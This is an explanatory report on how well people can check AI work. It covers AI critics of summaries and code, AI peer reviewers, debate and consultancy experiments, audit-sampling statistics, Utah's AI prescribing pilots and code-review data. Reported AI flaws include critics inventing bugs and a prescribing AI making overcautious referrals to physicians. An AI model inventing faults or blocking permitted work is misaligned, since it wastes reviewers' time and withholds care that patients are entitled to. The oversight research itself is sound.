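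A computer proof checker can reduce how much a mathematician has to read. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof in 11 days, producing 13 million lines along the way. Reading those lines at one per second, without sleeping, would take five months. With the checker, a mathematician only has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

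Anthropic and the company Theorem have applied the same approach to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET.

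The specifications came from fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The project automatically converted these tests into formal statements. A fuzz test can try only some inputs, but the proofs cover every input up to 64 MB. While working on the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

People still have to judge whether a specification states the right property. The proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) show that a program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A calendar library could return the wrong date every time and still pass. The proofs also cover only 239 test programs running on a mathematical model of a chip and operating system. A reviewer has to decide whether those tests use the important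 parts of each library and whether the model is close enough to a real computer.

A specification can require more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows the published standard for its data format. A reviewer has to understand that standard to know what the proof guarantees, which takes more reading than a rule against crashes.

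Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the right model and assumptions. They work for a verification company, so they have a commercial interest in that work, but the scope of the proofs for the 123 libraries supports their argument. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but is not confident in a system just because someone says it is verified, since verified systems can still have bugs.

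Even a very short specification can contain an error that is easy to miss. Suppose a specification requires a program to return a list of names in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no names out of order, and a proof checker would correctly accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required every original name to appear in the result. The specification takes only a few seconds to read, so lack of time would not explain why a reviewer approved it without that requirement.

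## Trials of AI critique and debate as help for human reviewers

A reviewer who missed the gap in that specification would probably see it as soon as someone asked what happens to the names. A critique, a written list of an output's flaws, prompts reviewers in the same way, and researchers have tested whether an AI can write useful ones. If reviewers recognise an overlooked flaw as soon as a critique points it out, their difficulty was finding it. A critique can also improve their judgment by supplying a fact they lacked, or convince them of a flaw that isn't there.

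### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested a model's critiques of summaries up to a paragraph long. Each summary covered one aspect of a longer passage, such as a story's setting. Paid labelers had to list every flaw they could find, and in half of the conditions they also saw up to eight of the critiques. The summaries were written by either the model or people. The researchers asked for some of the human-written ones to include a flaw that was hard to detect.

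With the model's help, labelers listed about 50% more flaws, and the share of model-written summaries in which they found any flaw rose from 54% to 78%. Some of those criticisms could have been false, so the planted flaws are a better test. Labelers caught 45% of them with help and 27% without. The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether each criticism was valid, and the share they judged valid hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without).

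The labelers had no time limit, and their instructions told them to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. Without help, they still caught barely a quarter of the planted flaws. Help made little difference to how long they took. Lack of time therefore can't explain most of the misses. They could recognise many of the flaws they had missed once a critique mentioned them, which suggests they had failed to find them. They may have stopped reading too soon, since the instructions also told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

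Most of the model's critiques concerned something the summary had left out, so a critic that has read the whole source can partly make up for a summary's omissions. But even with the critiques, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can detect a poor answer without being able to write a critique that explains what is wrong with it.

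### Critiques of code

Two years later, OpenAI tried the method on programs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise Python code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and were asked to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. They rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI then trained the model towards the kind they preferred.

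For comparison, contractors from the same pool reviewed code themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per item. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors. The paper shows these rates only in a chart, without exact figures.

The researchers also tested bugs that had occurred naturally in ChatGPT's answers. On these bugs, contractors who did not know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a human's 63% of the time. A person had already noticed every bug in this set, so the result provides little evidence about natural bugs that people overlook.

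In one of the paper's examples, a program should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". It checks whether the file's location starts with "/safedir", and CriticGPT's critique was that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A programmer can confirm in seconds that "/safedir2" passes this check, but has to think of trying it first.

McAleese and colleagues examined the human critiques and give three reasons why contractors missed so much, in order of importance. The contractors made fewer comments than the models, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular Python library or subject, and some bugs were very hard to spot. Lack of reading time is not one of the reasons. Answers with planted bugs averaged only about 400 tokens in the training data, or perhaps 40 lines, so 50 minutes was enough to read one many times.

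Short reviews suggest that contractors put in less effort than they could have, or thought that one or two problems were enough. Missing knowledge limits how well reviewers can judge. But the researchers based the ranking on their reading of the critiques, not on an experiment that gave contractors more time, better pay or training in the relevant libraries.

Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers therefore tested teams in which contractors could edit a critique drafted by CriticGPT. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. The teams' critiques were much more thorough than those contractors wrote alone, and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those contractors wrote alone. The AI did most of the searching, and people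 used their judgment to remove some of its false alarms.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated flawless, most of it not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who saw the report agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious enough to substantially lower the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to 6% of the answers that the first had rated flawless.

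The 24% covers only answers that the critic had picked out, so these percentages do not show a fourfold improvement. If the critic had reported a problem in one answer in four, for example, contractors would have found serious flaws in 6% of all the answers, the same as without it, but they would have reread only a quarter of them. A critic can therefore reduce how much people have to read by selecting what to recheck, even if it doesn't help them judge any given answer better.

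In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem without running the code. They became much less accurate as the problems got harder, and an early AI critic did not raise their accuracy significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic could not find the bugs either. They had sampled many solutions to get a correct one, but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique.

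### Newer critics and scientific papers

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code. Newer models can examine a long document with its data and software, and have begun to review scientific papers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some reviews came from the journals' own reviewers and others from three AI models, which could read the supplementary files and code and search the web. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms.

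The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The table compares the AI models with the human reviewers the scientists considered best and worst for each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
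| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI models made more false criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often important. All three models scored higher than the best humans on the combined measure, though only GPT-5.2's lead was statistically significant.

The percentages make the AI models look better in one respect, because each model could make at most five criticisms per paper, whereas people could write as many as they liked. An author who wants to know everything wrong with a paper would care about the total, and the best human reviewers produced more than twice as many criticisms that met all three standards as GPT-5.2 did. The AI reviews also had a fixed format with quoted evidence, which may have raised their scores for evidence and made them easy to recognise.

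About 26% of the AI criticisms had no equivalent in the human reviews, and about 82% of these were correct, so the AI models found real problems that the human reviewers had not noticed or had not thought worth mentioning. The three models together raised only 46% of the criticisms that people had made. They commented on the same part of the paper for 83% of the human criticisms, but often identified a different problem there.

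Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding more people. Two AI models made the same criticism in about 21% of comparisons, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. The scientists' comments suggest that the models share weaknesses, such as poor knowledge of a subfield's usual methods, losing track of material across long files, and overemphasizing minor issues. A panel of AI critics could therefore agree on a false alarm or miss the same flaw.

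Kim and colleagues did not test whether these criticisms would help a human reviewer catch more flaws. An expert would have to take the time to sort the correct criticisms from the roughly one in six that were wrong. The scientists spent an average of more than four hours on each paper's human and AI criticisms. Even then, two scientists who rated the same criticism disagreed 14% of the time about whether it was correct.

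### The cost of checking suggestions

Meta measured how much of reviewers' time AI suggestions can take up. When a reviewer comments on a problem in a pull request, the company's system writes a proposed fix. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials. In the first, both the code's author and its reviewers saw the proposed fix.

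Pull requests then spent 5.5% longer in review. Reviewers also spent either 5.5% or 6.7% longer looking at them (the paper gives both figures). Engineers said this was because they felt obliged to check the AI's fix before approving the pull request. With that increase, reviewers working a fixed number of hours can get through 5–6% fewer pull requests.

In the second trial, Meta hid the fixes from reviewers unless they chose to open them. Viewing time was only 1.2% higher than without the system, a difference that could easily be chance. Authors applied about the same share of fixes in both trials (10.5–10.7% of the comments that called for a code change), so the reviewers' extra checks seem to have changed few authors' decisions.

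Neither trial counted the bugs that got through. Hiding the fixes saved time partly because fewer people checked them, and Meta's figures can't show whether those checks were worth making. The trials do show why the kind of help matters, since a critique can point a reviewer to one suspicious line, while a proposed fix adds more code to review.

### Questioning an unreliable model

A reviewer can also question an AI directly. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested this with a method called sandwiching. The researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers compare their answers with those experts would accept.

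The study is unusual because its two tasks correspond to the two limits. One used 100 exam questions from MMLU, many requiring specialist knowledge the participants lacked. The other used 100 questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Most college-educated adults could answer these after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes.

On both tasks, people who could chat with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without help. These results come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each task for scoring far higher than the others without help (84% against 57% on the exam questions, and 89% against 49% on the stories) and higher than the model.

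*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants may have beaten the model on the exam questions by answering those they already knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. This explanation is simpler than supposing that they could tell when the model was wrong.

People could outscore a model by copying it whenever they don't know the answer, without evaluating anything it tells them. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score roughly 57%, as the four participants did. If a model is right 65% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer, copying it instead of guessing would raise their score to about 80%, 15 points above the model's.

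The strategy helps less as models become more accurate. If the model were right 98% of the time, the same person would improve on its score by less than one percentage point. They would catch its errors only on questions they could have answered without it, so the strategy wouldn't help them check work that is beyond them.

Recchia and colleagues base their explanation on the conversation records. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached a wrong one. The gap was larger in a repeat of the experiment (3.6 against 5.8). If careful questioning had exposed the model's errors, longer conversations might have led to better answers.

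This is weak evidence at best, because people probably ask more about harder questions, which they would get wrong more often even if asking helped. Conversation length also had no clear relationship with accuracy on the stories, where participants lacked reading time and may have combined what they had skimmed with what the model told them.

### Questions on which people know little

Recchia and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with questions that few participants could answer from memory. Each of the 192 participants received four questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they chose one of two answers, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

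Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the model. They would have scored 75% by copying its original answers, so their attempts to judge it made the results slightly worse.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) answered it correctly. Judging from the overall score, participants also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. Some of the 72 correct answers owed little to the participants' judgment. In 20 cases, the model switched to arguing for the right option during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out a contradiction or worked out the answer from several of the model's replies. Contradictions would be harder to find in a more consistent model.

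Half of the participants read an AI-written argument for each option before the conversation. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the overall gain was not significant. They were, however, significantly more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong. Those questions made up a quarter of the total, so if the whole difference came from them, accuracy on them was about 16 points higher.

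Seeing both sides made people less inclined to adopt the model's view. In Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who saw both sides caught more errors than those who saw a single explanation, but their false alarm rate also doubled. Recchia and colleagues found no such trade-off, which would mean people judged better rather than just becoming more suspicious. But they had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs repeating.

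The median time per question in this experiment was seven minutes, which may have been too short, and participants could not look anything up. A second study therefore gave 106 British freelancers about 20 minutes of online research for each of 48 similar questions. They first saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning. Half also received a list of things to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

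The list of suggestions did not make participants more accurate. Those who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Experts thought that only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the quality of the suggestions explains part of the failure. Later participants could earn $15 for each correct answer and were allowed to research for longer than 20 minutes, but few took the extra time.

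The research also made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. The increase was smaller when GPT-4 was wrong, so people learned something. But they may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any detail of its reasoning, even if that detail didn't settle the question. The formula for the catch rate assumes that extra time never makes a reviewer worse, but it can if people spend that time looking for support for an answer they already believe.

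Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. The best two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and the worst two got 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points for those without AI and 4 to 6 for those with it, compared with the roughly 6 that luck alone would produce on 48 questions.

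This pattern would make sense if GPT-4's answers helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. The comparison is tentative because the group was very small and was recruited separately. Still, the two best scores show that a capable person could find most of the answers online, so most participants were probably limited by how well they searched and interpreted what they found, rather than by time.

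### Debates about stories the judge has not read

The theory of debate assumes that a human judge will choose correctly between the two AIs. Experiments with human judges test this assumption, though usually in settings that favour debate.

As McAleese and colleagues point out, earlier studies mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read. The stories come from the collection that Bowman and colleagues used. Judges must rely on the debaters to learn what happens in the story, but the questions need no special expertise. A good result therefore shows that debate can replace reading, but not that it helps someone who has read everything and still can't tell which side is right.

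Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer. In experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. According to Recchia and colleagues, both teams found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with a stronger adviser, and so made more mistakes. But in debates, judges were more accurate when the AIs were more persuasive. This supports a central idea of debate, that persuasive skill does less harm when someone equally skilled argues the other side.

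An adviser that is wrong half of the time is easy for debate to beat, because a judge who always agrees with it will score only 50%. Real AI systems, however, usually give the answer they consider best. In open consultancy, where the adviser chooses its own side, a judge can do well just by agreeing. Always agreeing would have scored 75% in the experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) made this harder comparison with weak AI models as judges. Recchia and colleagues report that debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy. It made judges more accurate when the model under review was wrong and less accurate when the model was right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with debate or any similar method than with open consultancy by a leading model.

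Another experiment with AI judges, by Engels and colleagues (2025), varied the abilities of both judges and debaters. Judges won more often when they were more capable models, while more capable debaters made no difference. But the questions did not get harder, so the stronger judges may just have known more of the answers, which is the same problem as with the exam questions. The result would be more encouraging if they had won by weighing arguments better.

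Most debate experiments also start with a neutral judge. But a person who reviews an AI's code or report normally sees the output before hearing any argument about it, and may already have a general impression that the system is reliable. Recchia and colleagues argue that this can bias a judge even if nobody presents the AI's case, because the judge can often guess what the AI would say. They recommend testing debate and other methods on judges who already lean towards the AI's answer, and measuring whether extra time makes those judges more accurate when the answer is wrong.

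## What checking a random sample can and cannot show

An organisation can estimate how often its AI is wrong by checking an audit sample, which is a subset of the AI's outputs, and giving reviewers as long as they need on each item. Reading speed then matters much less. But sampling doesn't improve reviewers' judgment, so they will still miss any flaws they can't recognise.

### Why a small sample is enough

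Suppose reviewers check 400 outputs at random and find flaws in 5% of them. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the true rate is probably within about two percentage points of 5%. At 95% confidence, the usual formula for this margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of the sample that is flawed and n is the number of checks. The formula does not include the total number of outputs, and a correction for that total matters only when the sample is a large part of it. With 400 checks, the margin is 1.7 percentage points for a system that has produced 1,000 outputs, and 2.1 points for one that has produced 10,000 or a million.

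At ten minutes each, 400 checks take 67 hours. Checking all million outputs would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work. But halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks.

Checking a random sample shows roughly how common errors are but stops very few of them. The imaginary team in the first section caught about 13.5 of 50 flaws a day by reading all 1,000 outputs quickly. If the same reviewers instead spent 24 minutes on each of 100 random outputs, they would catch almost 60% of the flaws in those outputs, which is their ceiling. But the sample would contain about five flaws, so they would catch about three and miss the other 47 or so. Sampling is therefore useful for deciding whether to keep using a system, or when someone can still correct errors later.

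### What a clean sample rules out

If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of n cases, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most about 3/n. Doctors call this the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

If a share p of outputs is flawed and reviewers catch every flaw, the chance that n random checks all find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if 300 checks find no errors, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, each check is half as likely to reveal one, and the limit doubles to about 2%.

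| Clean checks | Limit if reviewers catch every error | Limit if they catch half | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 500 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 50,000 hours |

The last row represents about 25 years of full-time work. Sampling by people is therefore a practical way to detect common errors, but not to rule out a rare disaster. For very rare failures, the limit is again how much people can read.

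The limit also applies only to the average error rate. If 300 clean checks are spread evenly across 30 drugs, each drug gets ten, and ten clean checks are still compatible with an error rate of up to 26% for that drug.

People can also misread the limit as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such a cautious figure in later calculations may backfire, and they recommend combining the sample with earlier knowledge. Suppose an organisation has already found two errors in 2,000 checks. Another 300 clean checks bring its estimated error rate to about 0.09%, so a manager who planned for 1% would expect about eleven times as many errors as the estimate implies. Pooling the checks makes sense only if the system has stayed much the same, because a new model may fail in new ways.

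### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers miss some flaws and object to some sound items. The share they flag is therefore:

flagged rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of flawed outputs, wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, and flag 8% of a sample overall. The true rate of flawed outputs is then (8 − 5)/(60 − 5), or about 5.5%. In a sample of 1,000, about 55 outputs would be flawed. The reviewers would flag 33 of these, along with 47 of the 945 sound ones. The estimated flaw rate would be right even though more than half of the flags were wrong.

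An organisation can therefore measure quality with mediocre reviewers if it knows how often they are wrong, because extra reading can make up for their weak judgment. In this example, it needs nearly five times as many checks as it would with perfect reviewers to get the same precision.

This stops being practical when flaws are rare. If 0.1% of outputs were flawed, 100,000 outputs would include 100 flawed ones. The same reviewers would flag 60 of them and 4,995 sound outputs, so only about 1.2% of the flagged items would be flawed. They would flag 5.055% of all outputs, compared with 5% if there were no flaws. Telling those two figures apart would take about 600,000 checks, even if the organisation knew the false alarm rate exactly.

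A second, more careful review of the flagged items can help. If better reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept all 60 real flaws, more than half of the remaining flags would be correct. These reviewers would need to check only about 5% of the outputs, but they could not find the 40 flaws that nobody had flagged.

### Measuring the catch rate

The correction works only with good estimates of the reviewers' error rates. Planting known errors among the real outputs is one way to estimate the catch rate. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 60%, but with so few errors it could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. In the example above, that uncertainty alone would put the true error rate between 4.5% and 7.3%.

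The false alarm rate takes even more work to measure. Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 10 of 200 items that are known to be sound. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 3%, which would raise the estimate in the example to almost 9%, or as high as 9%, which would push the estimate below zero. Measuring the rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 sound items, and someone would first have to establish that each one was sound.

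If natural errors are harder to find than the planted ones, and the reviewers catch only 40% of the natural errors, the true error rate in the example is 8.6% instead of 5.5%.

Double review avoids this problem because it uses natural errors. Two people check the same outputs separately and compare their lists. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's flaws. If the second reviewer also found half of all the flaws, as the method assumes, there are 30 in total (20 × 15 / 10). Together the reviewers found 25, so they both missed an estimated five. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked animals are in a second catch.

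The calculation assumes that a flaw one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find, but some flaws are hard for everyone. Suppose there are 20 obvious flaws, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching, and 20 subtle ones, which each has a 10% chance of catching. Each reviewer finds about 20 flaws, and about 16 are on both lists. The method then gives an estimated total of about 24, so the reviewers appear to have missed about one flaw when they have missed about 16 of the 40.

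If neither reviewer can recognise a certain kind of flaw, those flaws do not affect the estimate. Adding 20 of them to the first example would raise the true total to 50, but the estimate would stay at 30. This is a realistic worry, because the students who judged AI-written programs for Wen and colleagues tended to make the same mistakes. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look for different things. A security specialist and a database specialist, for example, may find few of the same flaws.

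Planted errors can expose a blind spot that the reviewers share if someone outside the team knows which kind of error to plant. Otherwise the organisation has to wait for evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers, such as a program crashing or a patient not getting better.

### Random and risk-targeted samples

Organisations often prefer to check the outputs that look most dangerous, as Meta does when it scores code changes by risk. This catches more errors for the same effort. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs. A risk score picks out 1,000 of them, which contain 60 flaws, and the other 9,000 contain 40. Suppose also that reviewers have time for 500 checks and make no mistakes.

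| How reviewers spend 500 checks | Flaws they find on average | Whether they can estimate the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 5 | Yes |
| All on high-risk outputs | 30 | No |
| 250 at random from each group | 16 | Yes, after weighting |

Reviewers who look only at the high-risk group learn that 6% of it is flawed, but nothing about the other 9,000 outputs. They can't assume those are safe, since the risk score may miss a new kind of failure. The mixed plan samples both groups. If reviewers find flaws in 6% of the high-risk sample and 0.4% of the other, they can weight each rate by the size of its group to estimate that about 1% of all outputs are flawed. The mixed plan finds three times as many flaws as the purely random one, and its estimate is slightly more precise.

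Random checks of the low-risk sentences left to the AI would have been useful in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. A sample of 200 would have contained about 15 of the errors that no human rater saw.

A random sample can also test whether the rule for choosing which cases to review works. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the cheapest review rule that reaches a target accuracy on one set of cases, then testing that rule unchanged on another representative set. Without the second set, an organisation that tries many rules could choose one that met the target by chance.

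The team, most of whom work at Scale AI, tried this with 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5%), but for them to qualify at a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The amount of human reading therefore depends on how well an organisation can tell which outputs are likely to be wrong, as well as on how many are wrong.

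### From full review to sampling in Utah

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 moves from full review to sampling. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how Nolla Health's AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments to adults with acne. The AI uses photographs of the face and other patient data, and can choose only from preapproved treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

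The second stage saves little reading, because physicians still look back over the AI's prescriptions daily. Patients no longer have to wait for approval, but an error can reach them before anyone notices. That risk is easier to accept for an acne cream than for a drug that could do serious harm within a day. Physicians save a lot of time only when they move to checking weekly samples.

If physicians found nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 3%. After 600 clean cases, the limit would be 0.5%, or 1% if the physicians caught only half of the errors. Either limit may be good enough for mild acne, but samples this small would reveal little about a severe reaction that affects one patient in 100,000.

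The physicians will probably disagree with the AI sometimes. According to Nolla, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real-world cases. That rate alone doesn't show how often the AI is wrong or how many of its errors clinicians catch. Agreement would be 96% if the AI were perfect and clinicians wrongly objected to 4% of its prescriptions. It would also be 96% if the AI were wrong 10% of the time and clinicians caught 40% of its errors and raised no false alarms. Planting some unsuitable prescriptions in the review queue, while making sure that none could reach a patient, would help distinguish these cases.

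The larger the weekly sample, the sooner the third stage would reveal a problem. With 20 checks a week, reviewers would need 15 weeks to reach 300 checks. If an update raised the error rate from 1% to 5%, a week's sample would still have a 36% chance of containing no errors.

Patients provide a separate check. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that they have weekly follow-ups and move to a clinician if they aren't getting the results they want. The follow-ups could reveal unsuitable treatments that the reviewing physicians had approved. The company's chief medical adviser hopes to extend the service to patients aged 13 and over. Results from adults would be weak evidence about teenagers, so the company would need a new sample.

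In another Utah pilot, which uses the company Legion's AI, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 renewal requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before monthly random samples begin, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. An AI with a long-run disagreement rate of 3% would still have about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first stage. The second stage is much stricter, and even an AI with a 2% rate would pass it only about once in 200 attempts. But any system would pass both stages if the physician approved everything.

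### What one pilot's published results show

Utah has published results from an older pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the first five months, when physicians reviewed every decision. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time.

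Out of 100 requests, the first physician accepted about 66 renewals. The second physician accepted another four that the first did not, and neither accepted the remaining two. The AI referred the other 28 requests to a physician, who judged about nine of those referrals overcautious.

The 97% figure overstates how often physicians agreed with the AI, because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had reviewed every renewal, they might have questioned some that the first had accepted, and the share that both accepted could not have been higher than 91%.

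A request for more information doesn't prove that the AI made an error either. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives confirmatory lab results as an example of what the physicians wanted. The two physicians reached different verdicts on about 6% of the renewals, twice the share that neither accepted. Because the reviewers differed that often, the agreement rate can't show whether the AI's error rate is 1% or 3%.

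Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but does not give the number of cases. If it contained 100 renewals, 91% agreement would be compatible with a long-run rate from 84% to 95%. With 1,000, the range would be 89% to 93%. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, although the state has started an independent review.

According to Nurse.org's *Prescription Refills by AI?*, Doctronic reported before the launch that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The drop to 91% for prescription renewals is too large to be due to chance. It more likely reflects the difference between the two tasks, and physicians may have applied different standards to them.

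According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months into the pilot Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a clinician still had to authorise every request, so the absence of reported incidents is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be alone.

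Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the plan is to review about 10% at random. Counting each class separately at first makes sense because a good average could hide a problem with one kind of drug. A flat 10% is less efficient because precision depends on the number of checks. A class with 50 renewals a month would get five checks, too few to show much, while one with 5,000 would get 500.

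This review could miss some errors however large the sample, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention another drug and the AI didn't ask about it, both physicians could approve a dangerous combination, and the case would count as agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' electronic health records. Even if the pilot doesn't require this for every renewal, auditors could obtain the records for a random sample, with patients' consent, and see how often the extra information changes the decision.

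## What company records show about review of AI-written code

Programmers' tools record far more about each review than Utah's pilots have published. They store when someone submitted a change, who read it, what the reviewers wrote and what happened to the change later, so researchers can compare hundreds of companies before and after they adopted AI. These records are a good measure of how much there is to review and how long it takes, but they don't show what share of flaws reviewers caught, because nobody knows how many flaws the code contained.

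### From pull request to release

A programmer usually works on a separate branch of the code, so that unfinished changes don't affect anyone else. The programmer saves each small step as a commit and submits a pull request when the work is ready. Colleagues read the changes, comment and often ask for revisions. After a reviewer approves the final version, someone merges it into the main code, and the company later packages many merged changes into a release. If a merged change causes trouble, a programmer can undo it with another pull request, called a revert.

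A pull request first waits for a reviewer, and longer waits suggest that reviewers have too much to read. Active review then lasts until approval. It can take longer because the change is larger, the code is worse or the decision is harder, so a rise in active review time could reflect a limit on how much reviewers can read or on how well they can judge.

### Longer waits and longer reviews

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied companies that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks the work of engineering teams. The companies adopted AI at different times, so the economists compared how each company changed after adoption with how companies that had not yet adopted AI changed over the same period.

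The August 2026 version covers 718 firms. After adopting coding agents, they wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But they did not complete significantly more tasks in Jira, a program for tracking work, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%.

The November update uses data from 655 firms up to August 2026 and finds larger changes. Woodruff (2026) summarises its main results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

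| Measure | Change after firms adopted coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Waiting time before review | +59.9% |
| Active review time | +58.5% |
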